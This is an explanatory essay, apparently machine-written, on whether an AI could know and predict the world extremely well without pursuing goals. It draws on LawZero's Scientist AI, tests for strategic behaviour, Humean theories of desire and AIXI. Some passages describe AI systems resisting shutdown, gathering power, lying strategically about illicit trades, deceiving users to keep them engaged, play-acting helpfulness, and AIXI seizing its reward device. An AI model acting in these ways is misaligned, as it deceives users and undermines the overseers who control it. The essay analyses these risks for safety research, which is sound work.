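# Whether an AI system can know and model the world extremely well without behaving strategically

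## What the question asks

In people, knowing how the world works and acting to change it nearly always go together. AI safety researchers disagree about whether they must also go together in machines. Some hold that a system could reach superhuman knowledge and predictive skill without ever choosing its outputs to bring about an outcome it favours. Others hold that such knowledge requires goals, that training produces goals along with it, or that the system acquires goals as soon as somebody puts it to work. The dispute matters because the best-known arguments that advanced AI is dangerous concern the pursuit of goals. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so a capable system has a reason to resist shutdown and gather power if it has a goal, but not if it has only knowledge.

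Suppose an AI system forecasts wars, market prices and the results of experiments better than any person. A diplomat asks it whether a ceasefire will hold until March, and it gives a 30% chance. That forecast may change what the diplomat does, and the ceasefire may survive or collapse as a result. The question is whether a system that can predict these effects must also start choosing its forecasts to influence the ceasefire.

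Part of such a system already exists in AI forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. ForecastBench's questions draw on conflict data, economic series, share prices and prediction markets. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, and the institute grants that its extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time. A contest against live opponents avoids that problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 round on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but by only 0.26 points per question,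 a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Choosing between actions also requires answers to conditional questions, such as what happens to the stock market if a given party wins. Experts whom Alexander (2026) consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still placed AI forecasters behind the best humans on these questions.

The dispute predates today's AI systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged safety researchers to consider "tool AI", software that works out answers and leaves people to act on them. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superhuman ability could arrive as a collection of services for bounded tasks, without a single agent running them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has been the leading advocate of non-agentic AI since 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist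 AI", a highly knowledgeable predictor with no goals of its own. Bengio's institute, LawZero, is now trying to build it.

### Predictors, planners and language models

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what happens, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. The definition does not specify what the system does with its predictions.

A predictor only reports them. Its output is a probability or a forecast, and its training consists in matching data. For an event y in a situation x it returns P(y | x), the probability of y given x. A planner compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks the one that scores best on a goal. In the usual formula it gives each action a the score

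Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | do(a)) is the probability of an outcome if the system takes action a, and U(o) is a number for how much the goal favours that outcome. Both kinds of system can contain the same world model. Only the planner has a U.

Developers begin building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, by training a network to predict how a piece of text continues. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well can demand a lot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which is training that makes behaviour more likely when its results score well. Many also place the model in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds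 it queries and acts on its answers. Either step can introduce a goal that the base model lacked.

### The three pillars of agency

"Agent" is a looser word than "planner". *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, tries to define it through three components of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours behaviour that leads to some outcomes over others, as a chess engine favours winning over losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

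Fornasiere and colleagues use the example of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Suppose it reads scans and reports the probability of a tumour. Standard training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If 30% of scans of a certain kind show a tumour, the average penalty is smallest when the program reports 30%. If the designer counts every tumour twice in training, the best report becomes 2p/(1+p), where p is the true frequency, so the program reports 46% for the same scans. Fornasiere and colleagues class the ordinary version as not goal-directed, because its answer follows from the observations, but they credit the double-weighted version with a preference. Its answer also depends on a weight that the designer could have set differently.

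On this account, removing any one pillar sharply reduces the danger. An intelligent system with a goal but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goal has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The claim at issue is that a system can be very intelligent while its goal-directedness stays near zero. Affordances are hard to remove entirely. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that even a system confined to a sealed computer can act through the people who operate it. The 30% that the diplomat reads is already such an action.

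### A test for strategic behaviour

Strategic behaviour is output chosen because it is predicted to affect later events, including how others respond, in a way that favours some outcome. The double-weighted classifier does not meet this definition, because its answers would lean just as far towards "tumour" if nobody read them.

The definition suggests testing a system by holding its beliefs fixed, changing which outcome it favours, and checking whether its output changes. Changing U in a planner can change which action ranks highest, but a pure predictor has no U to change. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly the same condition in its definition of "honest". The data, the prior assumptions and the type of model determine an honest predictor's answers, which do not depend on any preference about their effects.

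*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed a related test, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. Heading right therefore brings cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse heads left once it learns of the change. The test used here keeps the original probabilities and changes the mouse's preference instead. If the mouse is given an aversion to cheese, it also heads left. A rock that blocks a pipe well because it happens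 to be the right size would not change its behaviour under either test.

A thermostat shows why both tests are needed. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 23 degrees, the heating comes on even though the room's temperature reading has not changed, so the thermostat appears to pass one test. But it contains no prediction that heating warms a room. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools. The thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so its output does not depend on a predicted effect, and it is not strategic. Its designers would have adapted if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. They treat a policy learned by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process would adapt but the frozen policy generally would not. A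 frozen language model is harder to classify, since a user can describe the changed world in the prompt.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a related difficulty. It notes that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, even a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees. The paper concludes that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a reference point that somebody has to choose. The test rules out the broken thermostat, whose output never changes, but someone still has to decide where the system ends and which changes to try.

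A simpler system, such as a weather model, gives the same probability of rain on Saturday to a farmer who needs rain and a couple planning a wedding, and no part of it represents what either of them wants. But giving probabilities doesn't show that a system isn't strategic, because a probability can itself be chosen strategically. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a sports pundit who makes deliberately cautious predictions to avoid losing credibility. If the pundit stopped caring about reputation, the predictions would change even if the pundit's knowledge of football stayed the same.

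If a chess engine's goal is changed from winning to losing, the same analysis of the position leads to different moves. The engine is clearly strategic, and its calculations include the opponent's replies, but it is strategic only about the board. It doesn't represent the opponent's nerves or its own power supply, so no preference about them could change its moves. Even in chess, testing a system by changing its goal can be hard in practice. Some chess networks propose a move without searching through continuations. Their knowledge of the game and the goal of winning are encoded in the same weights, so nobody can change the goal without retraining them.

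A route-planning app keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its strategy. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort. If the scoring gives more weight to cost, the taxi takes another road, even though its map and traffic forecast haven't changed. The taxi is strategic about the trip. Whether it is strategic about other drivers depends on whether it predicts how they will react to it. Removing the scoring but keeping the traffic forecast would leave a predictor.

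### Schemers on the page

Language models make the test harder to apply because they often predict the behaviour of people with plans. Marks and colleagues show a story completed by a base model, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job and gives her a lukewarm reference. If we rewrite David as a loyal friend, the text will change. That change is little evidence that the model itself is strategic, because the rewrite alters the evidence about which words come next, and any predictor's output responds to evidence. David's scheme is part of what the model predicts, as a storm is part of what a weather model predicts. A test of whether the model itself behaves strategically would have to keep the story fixed and vary an outcome outside it, such as whether the reader goes on using the product.

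Nobody has settled what that would show for today's chatbots. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures. In one, called the "masked shoggoth" after a fictional monster, the network has aims of its own and play-acts a helpful assistant to serve them. In the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs a simulation, and any aims belong to the simulated character. The same uncertainty affects research on lie detectors for AI. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a prompt that casts a model as a secret agent with something to hide may produce only role-play, with no intent to create a false belief in anyone.

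*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) remarks that the distinction starts to look moot once the role-play can affect the world, for instance by email. If David is connected to a mail server, the combined system of model, character and mail program passes the test. When David's goal changes, the system sends different emails, chosen for their effect on the recipients, though the network inside may still only be predicting text.

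Deception is also a separate matter. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its results, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. The paper gives three ways a model might come to say, falsely, that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and generate something plausible, its training may have rewarded agreement with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Only in the last case did the model select the sentence for its effect. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the point with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the system trades and denies it, although no mechanism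 in it aims to deceive.

Shkolnikov also indicates how to detect strategic deception. A model that has made an illicit trade protects its gains by denying it, whereas a model that made no such trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model tends to tell the useful lie but not the useless one, it is probably lying because of the benefit. This applies the test for strategic behaviour to lying. Shkolnikov also asks for evidence that the strategy originated in the model, since a person who reads out a misleading script did not devise the deceit. That evidence helps explain where a strategy came from, but the test does not require it. A chess engine is strategic even though programmers gave it its goal. Strategic behaviour does not require deception either. A chess engine makes its moves in full view, and a system could steer people using only true statements, chosen and timed for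 effect.

### Four readings of the claim

"A system could know the world extremely well without behaving strategically" can mean four things:

1. Such a system is conceivable.
2. Someone could build one.
3. Practical training methods can reach one.
4. It stays that way in use.

Each reading of the question presupposes the ones before it, so disproving an early reading would also disprove all the later ones, while proving it would leave them open.

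Whether such a system is conceivable is a philosophical question, and experiments have little to contribute to it. An opponent has to find a contradiction in the idea, for example by showing that understanding something already involves caring about it. A coherent example is enough to support the idea on this reading, and Fornasiere and colleagues offer a simulator based on the laws of physics as an example of prediction without preference.

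Whether anyone could build such a system depends on whether a learner has to choose its own experiments to find out how the world works, and whether high competence at hard tasks already implies something like a goal. Theorems and working systems of the right kind are both relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that outside code or people can do the searching and experimenting, so the predictor itself need not act. The claim therefore needs to specify whether it covers the predictor alone or also the code and people around it.

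Even if a harmless predictor exists among the networks that fit the data, training in practice may produce a different one that forecasts just as well on every test but has acquired a goal. Evidence about this risk comes from experiments on trained models and theories of how training selects among networks. LawZero's safety theorem also addresses the risk by bounding the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it relies on assumptions about the training process that LawZero argues for and does not prove.

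Whether a non-strategic system stays that way in use depends partly on people. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn their proposed system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and feeding back what happened. Markets give people a strong incentive to do something similar. One founder told Alexander (2026), for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. To make money from a forecast, someone or something has to place bets, and code that places them for profit is a planner, even if the forecaster's probabilities are unchanged. For this reading of the question, the relevant evidence therefore concerns deployed systems, what surrounds them, and whether their forecasts change the events they describe.

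## Whether a mind could know a great deal and want nothing

Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that a belief on its own never moves anyone to act. If they are right, a system could hold any number of true beliefs and still have no motive to do anything.

### The Humean theory and direction of fit

The best-known modern defence of this view is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). On the Humean theory, a person has a motive to do something only if they desire some result and believe that doing it would help bring that result about. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the example of someone who comes to believe that the building is on fire. Law explains that Humeans accept that this belief will normally make the person leave at once, but hold that it does so only in combination with a separate desire, such as the desire to stay alive.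 A person without that desire could hold the same belief and stay in the building.

Smith argues that having a motive means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to change to match. A belief, by contrast, has to change to match the world. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration, in which a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The list is like a desire, and the record is like a belief.

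Smith also turns the metaphor into a definition. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive that perception, and disposes the person to make p true. An AI forecaster's estimate that a ceasefire will hold behaves like a belief by this definition, because it falls when the forecaster reads reports of shelling. A planner has both kinds of state. Its probabilities work like the detective's record, and U, which measures how much its goal favours each outcome, works like the shopping list.

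The definition has trouble with ordinary cases. Sobel and Copp describe a driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. They also describe Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers only while they are winning, so her desire for their success disappears when she sees evidence that they are losing. Counting only perceptions that the person accepts as evidence could repair the definition, but it would make the definition of belief circular, because accepting something as evidence already means believing something.

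Law goes further and argues that a single state can have both directions of fit. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you come to believe it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it. Law concludes that direction of fit cannot show that beliefs never motivate.

A defender of knowledge without strategy can accept all of this, because the defence doesn't need the full Humean theory, which holds that no belief can motivate by itself. A non-strategic knower is conceivable as long as the beliefs that don't motivate by themselves are enough to make up an excellent picture of the world. An opponent therefore has to show that knowing the world well requires at least one belief that does.

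### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Moral beliefs are the usual candidates for beliefs that motivate without a separate desire. When Charlie Crist, as governor of Florida, proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, he said he simply thought it was the right thing to do. A Humean would add that Crist must also have wanted to do the right thing. Many philosophers see no need for this further desire, and some hold that certain mental states, nicknamed "besires", both describe the world and motivate.

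If they are right, and if there are moral truths to know, a system that knew everything would have to care about some things. It would know that famine is bad, and so would have some motive to prevent one. Its knowledge would then determine part of what it wanted, contrary to the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

The standard counterexample is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but remains completely indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, moral belief does not motivate by itself. Opponents often reply that the amoralist makes no real moral judgments and only reports what other people call wrong.

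That reply lets a forecaster avoid the objection. To predict whether voters will punish a minister for taking bribes, a system needs to know what the voters think is wrong, and it can know this without holding any moral view. Even if the objection succeeds completely, it rules out only a system that wants nothing and knows the moral truths themselves. A system that wants nothing could still know every other fact, including what people approve of and how they act on it.

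Brain research hasn't settled the dispute. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that the available findings show at most that desires precede normal action, and many anti-Humeans already accept this. They disagree with Humeans about whether a moral belief can produce the desire. One ambitious version of the anti-Humean view holds that a rational person is motivated to make something true exactly to the extent that the person believes it good. David Lewis showed that this thesis leads to inconsistencies in a standard form of decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires by different rules (*Desire*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Other philosophers have since reformulated the thesis to avoid the result.

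### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), asked whether a mind needs any connection to behaviour. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground like plants, who have sensations, thoughts and beliefs and take a deep interest in the local weather. *Thought Experiments on Desire* (2018) describes them as wanting sunshine and light rain and being averse to heavy rain and dark clouds. They can't move or signal, and they have no disposition to try. The story still seems coherent, and a Weather Watcher under a black cloud seems to want the cloud gone.

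The Weather Watchers have many wants but never act on them, so they are not an example of a mind that knows a great deal and wants nothing. A creature with no wants would also have to lack their likes and dislikes. It would see the cloud, expect rain by evening and not mind either way. Such a creature seems no harder to imagine than the Weather Watchers. One might ask why it would think about the clouds rather than the grass, since a person's interests normally direct their attention. When a machine only answers questions, the person asking directs its attention.

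Some philosophers reply that the Weather Watchers do have hidden dispositions to act, because they would run for shelter if they had legs. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007) defends Strawson's answer that a thing is not disposed to act merely because it would act if it were turned into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud an opera, since it would applaud if somebody arranged it into an opera-goer. Milligan adds that what somebody would do if they changed their view of what is desirable does not show what they are disposed to do now. For example, Gandhi was not disposed to commit mass murder merely because he would have tried to if he had come to believe in it.

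The same restriction applies to AI forecasters. A forecaster would place bets if somebody built it into a trading program, but that doesn't mean the forecaster alone is disposed to bet. At most, it is disposed to acquire that disposition. Milligan cites Smith's reply *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the view that this distinction is a quibble. The distinction seems sound when the question is what the forecaster is like now, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about how easily somebody else could add the missing part.

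Strawson thought that wanting consists in liking and is closely tied to felt pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the story breaks the link between wanting and acting, but finds little argument for Strawson's positive claim, which Strawson called a tautology. If Strawson is right, a machine that feels nothing also wants nothing. But *Mental Reality* limits all mental properties to beings that have experiences, so on that view the machine would have no beliefs either. Strawson offers this limit as an intuition, without arguing for it.

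The kind of wanting Strawson describes is also not what makes a system dangerous. A Weather Watcher wants a great deal but doesn't select any actions. A chess engine presumably feels nothing, but it still selects moves for their effect on the game, so showing that a machine has no feelings would not show that it isn't strategic.

### Whether answering is enough

Many functionalists doubt that a creature with no disposition to act could have beliefs, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, compared beliefs to a map by which we steer. Daniel Dennett counts something as a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account of desire, which defines it by how it combines with belief to produce action, whatever it feels like.

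These definitions of belief and desire depend on each other. Believing that it is raining leads someone to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Without any desires, the belief leads to no characteristic behaviour, and nothing seems to make it a belief about rain. This would give an opponent the contradiction needed to show that a mind that knows things but wants nothing is inconceivable.

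The Weather Watchers are vulnerable to this argument because they do nothing at all, whereas a forecaster gives answers. If its estimate that the ceasefire will hold goes up, its answers about refugee numbers, bond prices and the next round of talks change as well. This pattern of changes distinguishes one belief from another at least as finely as most bodily behaviour does, since a person might carry an umbrella for shade, or because it belongs to somebody else, rather than because they expect rain. A functionalist could also count the effects that beliefs have on other beliefs. Owens (2014) defends a view of this kind, on which mental states are dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways.

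A functionalist can still object that answers reveal beliefs only if the speaker wants to tell the truth, so a forecaster must at least want to be accurate. Whether it does depends on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple definition, on which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This definition implies that a forecaster wants accuracy, but also that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer Smith's more demanding version, on which to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

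A forecaster that wanted accuracy in this stronger sense would look for any way to raise its score. It might persuade its operators to ask easier questions, or make the world more predictable. A pure predictor does neither, even if it could correctly tell a user that both would work. Its answers are enough to show what it believes, but if we also said that it wanted accuracy, we would wrongly expect it to try these methods.

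A belief can also make itself true without involving a desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who serves in a certain way because he believes that serving that way will cause a double fault, even though he doesn't want one.

Other theories of desire classify the Weather Watchers and the predictor differently:

| Theory | Wanting p means | Weather Watcher that likes sunshine | Pure predictor |
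|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring about p | Wants nothing | Wants nothing |
| Pleasure-based | being disposed to enjoy it when p seems true and dislike it when p seems false | Wants sunshine | Wants nothing unless it has feelings |
| Good-based | p appearing good to one | Wants sunshine if sunshine appears good to it | Wants nothing if nothing appears good to it |
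| Learning-based | using representations of p to drive learning from reward | Depends on how it learns | Wants nothing if it learned only by matching data |

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defends the learning-based theory, which allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. A machine's history matters more on this theory than on the others. Reinforcement learning looks much more like learning from reward than matching data does, so a system trained with it might have desires on this theory even if it only answered questions.

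### Whether understanding brings agency with it

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, argued in a 2022 essay that a mind cannot gain much new understanding without also gaining new values or new agency. The essay uses "values" to mean almost any way that parts of a mind shape each other or the world. It also assumes that minds come from agency, which defenders of non-agentic AI deny, so its arguments have to work without that assumption.

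One reason to doubt that a mind could know a great deal and want nothing is that understanding involves control inside the mind. The parts of an idea constrain each other, as the steps of a sorting program control the numbers they sort. Benson-Tilsen concedes that this simplest kind of control may involve no values at all. A richer case is a team strategy made up of the habits of players who have adapted to each other, but those players already want to win. The argument shows that knowledge has structure, but not that the structure favours any outcome in the world.

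The part of a mind that understands something can also control the parts that don't, because it has to give them predictions or recommendations, and they can't fully check whether that advice is neutral. A mind could work out Kirchhoff's laws of electric circuits again from fresh observations, but checking everything this way takes a lot of work, and spot checks might still leave the advising part some choice in what it says. For example, a doctor who reads 46% from the double-weighted tumour classifier can't tell from the number that the designer's weighting raised it. This is a good reason to distrust an expert whom nobody can check, but an honest expert has the same opportunities for influence as a dishonest one.

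Benson-Tilsen's best-known example supports the claim that understanding needs a mind to give it meaning. A computer can run a 3D simulation of a coffee cup, and the simulation contains some kind of knowledge about the cup. But it differs from a person's idea of a cup because it isn't connected to abilities to pick up, change, discuss, classify or learn more about the cup. Similarly, a student who had never met sequences, open covers or boundedness could hardly understand compactness, a concept in topology that builds on them.

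The cup example is a problem for the physics simulator that Fornasiere and colleagues offer as a case of prediction without preference. A simulator could track every atom of the cup without representing it as a cup. Somebody has to set up the simulation and work out from its output whether the tea will spill, and Benson-Tilsen could reply that the understanding belongs to that person. A better case would have to be a system that answers questions in the questioner's own terms.

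But most of the missing connections are to other knowledge. A system can classify cups and know that they break when dropped without wanting a drink. It would need the ability to act to pick up a cup, but not to predict what would happen if somebody else did. An astronomer can calculate the tides that a closer Moon would raise without being able to move the Moon. The example shows that isolated knowledge isn't understanding, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge around it has to include a goal.

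Benson-Tilsen adds that some understanding makes use of a whole agent. For example, if Bob is walking with his eyes closed, Alice can predict his short, careful steps by asking how she would walk, so her prediction uses her own ability to plan a walk. The prediction can still be only a description of Bob, just as a model that writes a story about a scheming colleague need not be scheming itself.

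The argument from new contexts comes closest to showing that understanding needs agency. Anyone's understanding of a subject is provisional, because the subject will matter later in situations nobody has considered. Someone who has met electricity only in circuits doesn't yet know what it does in nerves, and something has to decide that nerves are worth investigating. Whether the investigation requires experiments is a separate problem. But the system that holds the knowledge doesn't have to make that decision. Benson-Tilsen grants that new understanding can rely on existing agency, as when a person has an idea and works it into the rest of their thinking. A user who asks a predictor about nerves could supply the direction in the same way.

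Benson-Tilsen replies that this fails when understanding arrives faster than existing agents can absorb it, and that new agency then has to come with the new understanding, particularly if the understanding is to have large effects. This is a serious point about superhuman systems, whose users might not know what to ask and so would be under pressure to let the system direct its own inquiries. If they refused, much of the system's knowledge might go unused, but it is hard to see why it would stop existing.

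The essay also argues explicitly from the usefulness of knowledge. Scientists who were curious about radiation and hoped for abundant energy produced the understanding that later made nuclear weapons possible. Knowledge gained for one purpose helps agents with other purposes, which explains why agents want it and why it can be dangerous without having any goals of its own.

The argument from search is about how a system comes to exist. Suppose people run a program to search for solutions to problems they don't understand. Benson-Tilsen argues that the more new understanding the program finds, the more likely it is to be able to keep finding understanding without limit, and that anything with this ability is a mind with agency. The essay compares this with the "malign prior", the worry that an ideal method of prediction could end up containing hostile agents. Because the argument is about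 likelihood, it bears on what practical training would produce, but it cannot show that a knowledgeable system without goals is inconceivable.

Lastly, Benson-Tilsen considers how new concepts affect an agent's existing values. An agent's goals refer to the world as the agent conceives it, and new concepts change what it can conceive. If the agent absorbs them completely, its values shift. If it keeps them separate, it contains a second agency that conflicts with its own. Benson-Tilsen doubts that values always have to change, since an agent could follow advice based on new concepts only where the consequences have a clear meaning in its old ones. The dilemma arises only for an agent that already has values, so it does not apply to a predictor without them.

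Benson-Tilsen's arguments therefore don't show that a knowledgeable system that wants nothing is a contradiction, if someone else can ask the questions and use the answers. They do make it harder to imagine such a system working entirely alone.

### People who rarely start anything

Strawson thought that some people with brain injuries might resemble the Weather Watchers, and neurologists have described patients who come fairly close. The basal ganglia are groups of cells deep in the brain that help start and select actions. Damage to them on both sides of the brain can cause "auto-activation deficit", also called loss of psychic self-activation. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, these patients tend to stay in the same place all day without speaking or taking any initiative. Outside prompting can partly reverse the condition for a time.

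Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one such patient for three years. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, had suffered a cardiac arrest after a heroin overdose and spent 15 days in a coma. Afterwards he didn't talk or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. He acknowledged that he was ill but didn't complain about it. When his doctors questioned him, he reported complete mental emptiness. He could speak more loudly for a while if they asked him to. He said he had no emotions but might have some in exceptionally intense situations, and his doctors could not provoke any.

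LD's intellect was impaired. Fifteen months after the cardiac arrest, he scored 99 on a test of non-verbal reasoning but only 79 on a verbal scale, where the average for both is 100. In a memory test he recalled 15 items without help, when about 39 is normal. By the three-year examination, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by roughly 75%, but most of his cognitive problems remained. Someone defending the idea that a mind can know a great deal and want nothing would hope to find the reverse, a patient whose intellect recovered without his drive.

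Two other patients whom Riveros and colleagues cite are more useful, because together they suggest that drive and at least some kinds of thinking depend on different circuits. One had damage on both sides to the lower part of the pallidum, a region of the basal ganglia, and lost self-activation but had no trouble with planning and mental control. The other had damage to the upper part, and had that trouble without losing self-activation. However, doctors have reported this kind of separation in very few patients. More often the problems occur together. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008), for example, describes a stroke patient who lacked initiative, had trouble with planning and control, and confabulated, producing false memories without meaning to deceive.

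These cases show that an adult brain can keep much of its knowledge, and use some of it on request, when it has almost stopped initiating anything on its own. LD's mental emptiness also offers Benson-Tilsen some support, because LD's spontaneous thinking seems to have stopped along with his spontaneous action, and other people had to draw out what he knew by asking him.

It is less clear that such patients want nothing. *Exploration Deficits* distinguishes failing to value things from valuing them but failing to act, and identifies auto-activation deficit with the failure to act. Such a patient might still want things, as a Weather Watcher does. Answering a doctor's questions also takes some willingness to cooperate. And an injury to an adult can't show how a mind could acquire its knowledge. LD learned what he knew during 26 years in which he presumably wanted things as other people do,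 so his case leaves open whether he could have learned it without ever wanting anything.

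## How a world model differs from a planner

A planner combines a world model with a goal and a rule for choosing actions. A system that only predicts could use the same world model. Several theorems show that a system that acts well must have a world model, but none of them shows that a system with a world model must act.

### One table, opposite choices

Suppose a system can take action a or action b, and each leads to outcome G or outcome H. Its whole world model is this table:

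| | Probability of G | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Action b | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The table shows what would happen under either action, but it gives no reason to choose one. Choosing requires values for G and H and a rule such as "pick the action with the highest expected utility", where expected utility is the usual name for a planner's score. Changing the values can change the choice even though the table stays the same. If G is worth 1 and H is worth 0, action a scores 0.9 and action b scores 0.2, so the rule picks a. If the values are swapped, a scores 0.1 and b scores 0.8, so the rule picks b.

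In general, a's score minus b's score is 0.7 × (U(G) − U(H)), where U is the value of an outcome. The rule picks a if G has the higher value and b if H does, and the two actions tie if the values are equal. Even if the system learned that the first probability is really 0.93, or added a million more actions to its table, it would still have nothing that ranks G above H.

### From Solomonoff induction to AIXI

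The separation between a world model and a planner holds even for the most powerful predictor anyone has defined, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It gives every computer program that could have produced the observations so far a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight. Solomonoff induction then predicts what comes next by averaging the programs' predictions by weight. After the digits 010101, for example, short programs that keep repeating "01" have most of the weight, so the next digit is very probably 0.

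In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an ideal agent called AIXI. The programs now also take the agent's actions as input, so the weighted vote gives the probability of each observation after a given action. Each observation includes a number called the reward. AIXI searches the possible courses of action up to a time limit, working backwards from the last step, and takes the first action of the course with the highest expected total reward.

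Without the search, AIXI would still be a predictor with an enormous version of the two-action table. For instance, the table might list a very high reward for taking control of the device that issues the agent's rewards. The predictor would report this if asked, whereas AIXI would take control of the device, as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, pointed out from Hutter's equations.

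No real computer can run either method, so AIXI is not evidence about what engineers can build or what training produces. It does show that even unlimited predictive ability does not determine which action to take until somebody specifies a quantity to maximise.

A world model and a goal can remain separate even when both are expressed as probabilities, as in active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents that hold beliefs about the state of the world and also "prior preferences", which assign high probability to the observations the agent wants. These agents combine the two only when they select a policy. In the two-action case, an agent that wanted G would have a second distribution beside the table, with G likely, and would lean towards the action whose results matched it. Some theorists would merge beliefs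 and preferences into a single class of expectations, but the agent would still need a goal, because data about where a and b lead can't determine which outcome it should favour.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem connecting models with action is more than fifty years old. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, that responds to the state of some system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes are as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

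H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and H(Z) is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. If it gave the response with the more common outcome more often, the outcomes would become more predictable, so the regulator can't have been optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without doing worse, and the state of the system then determines its response. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and they concluded that their theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory".

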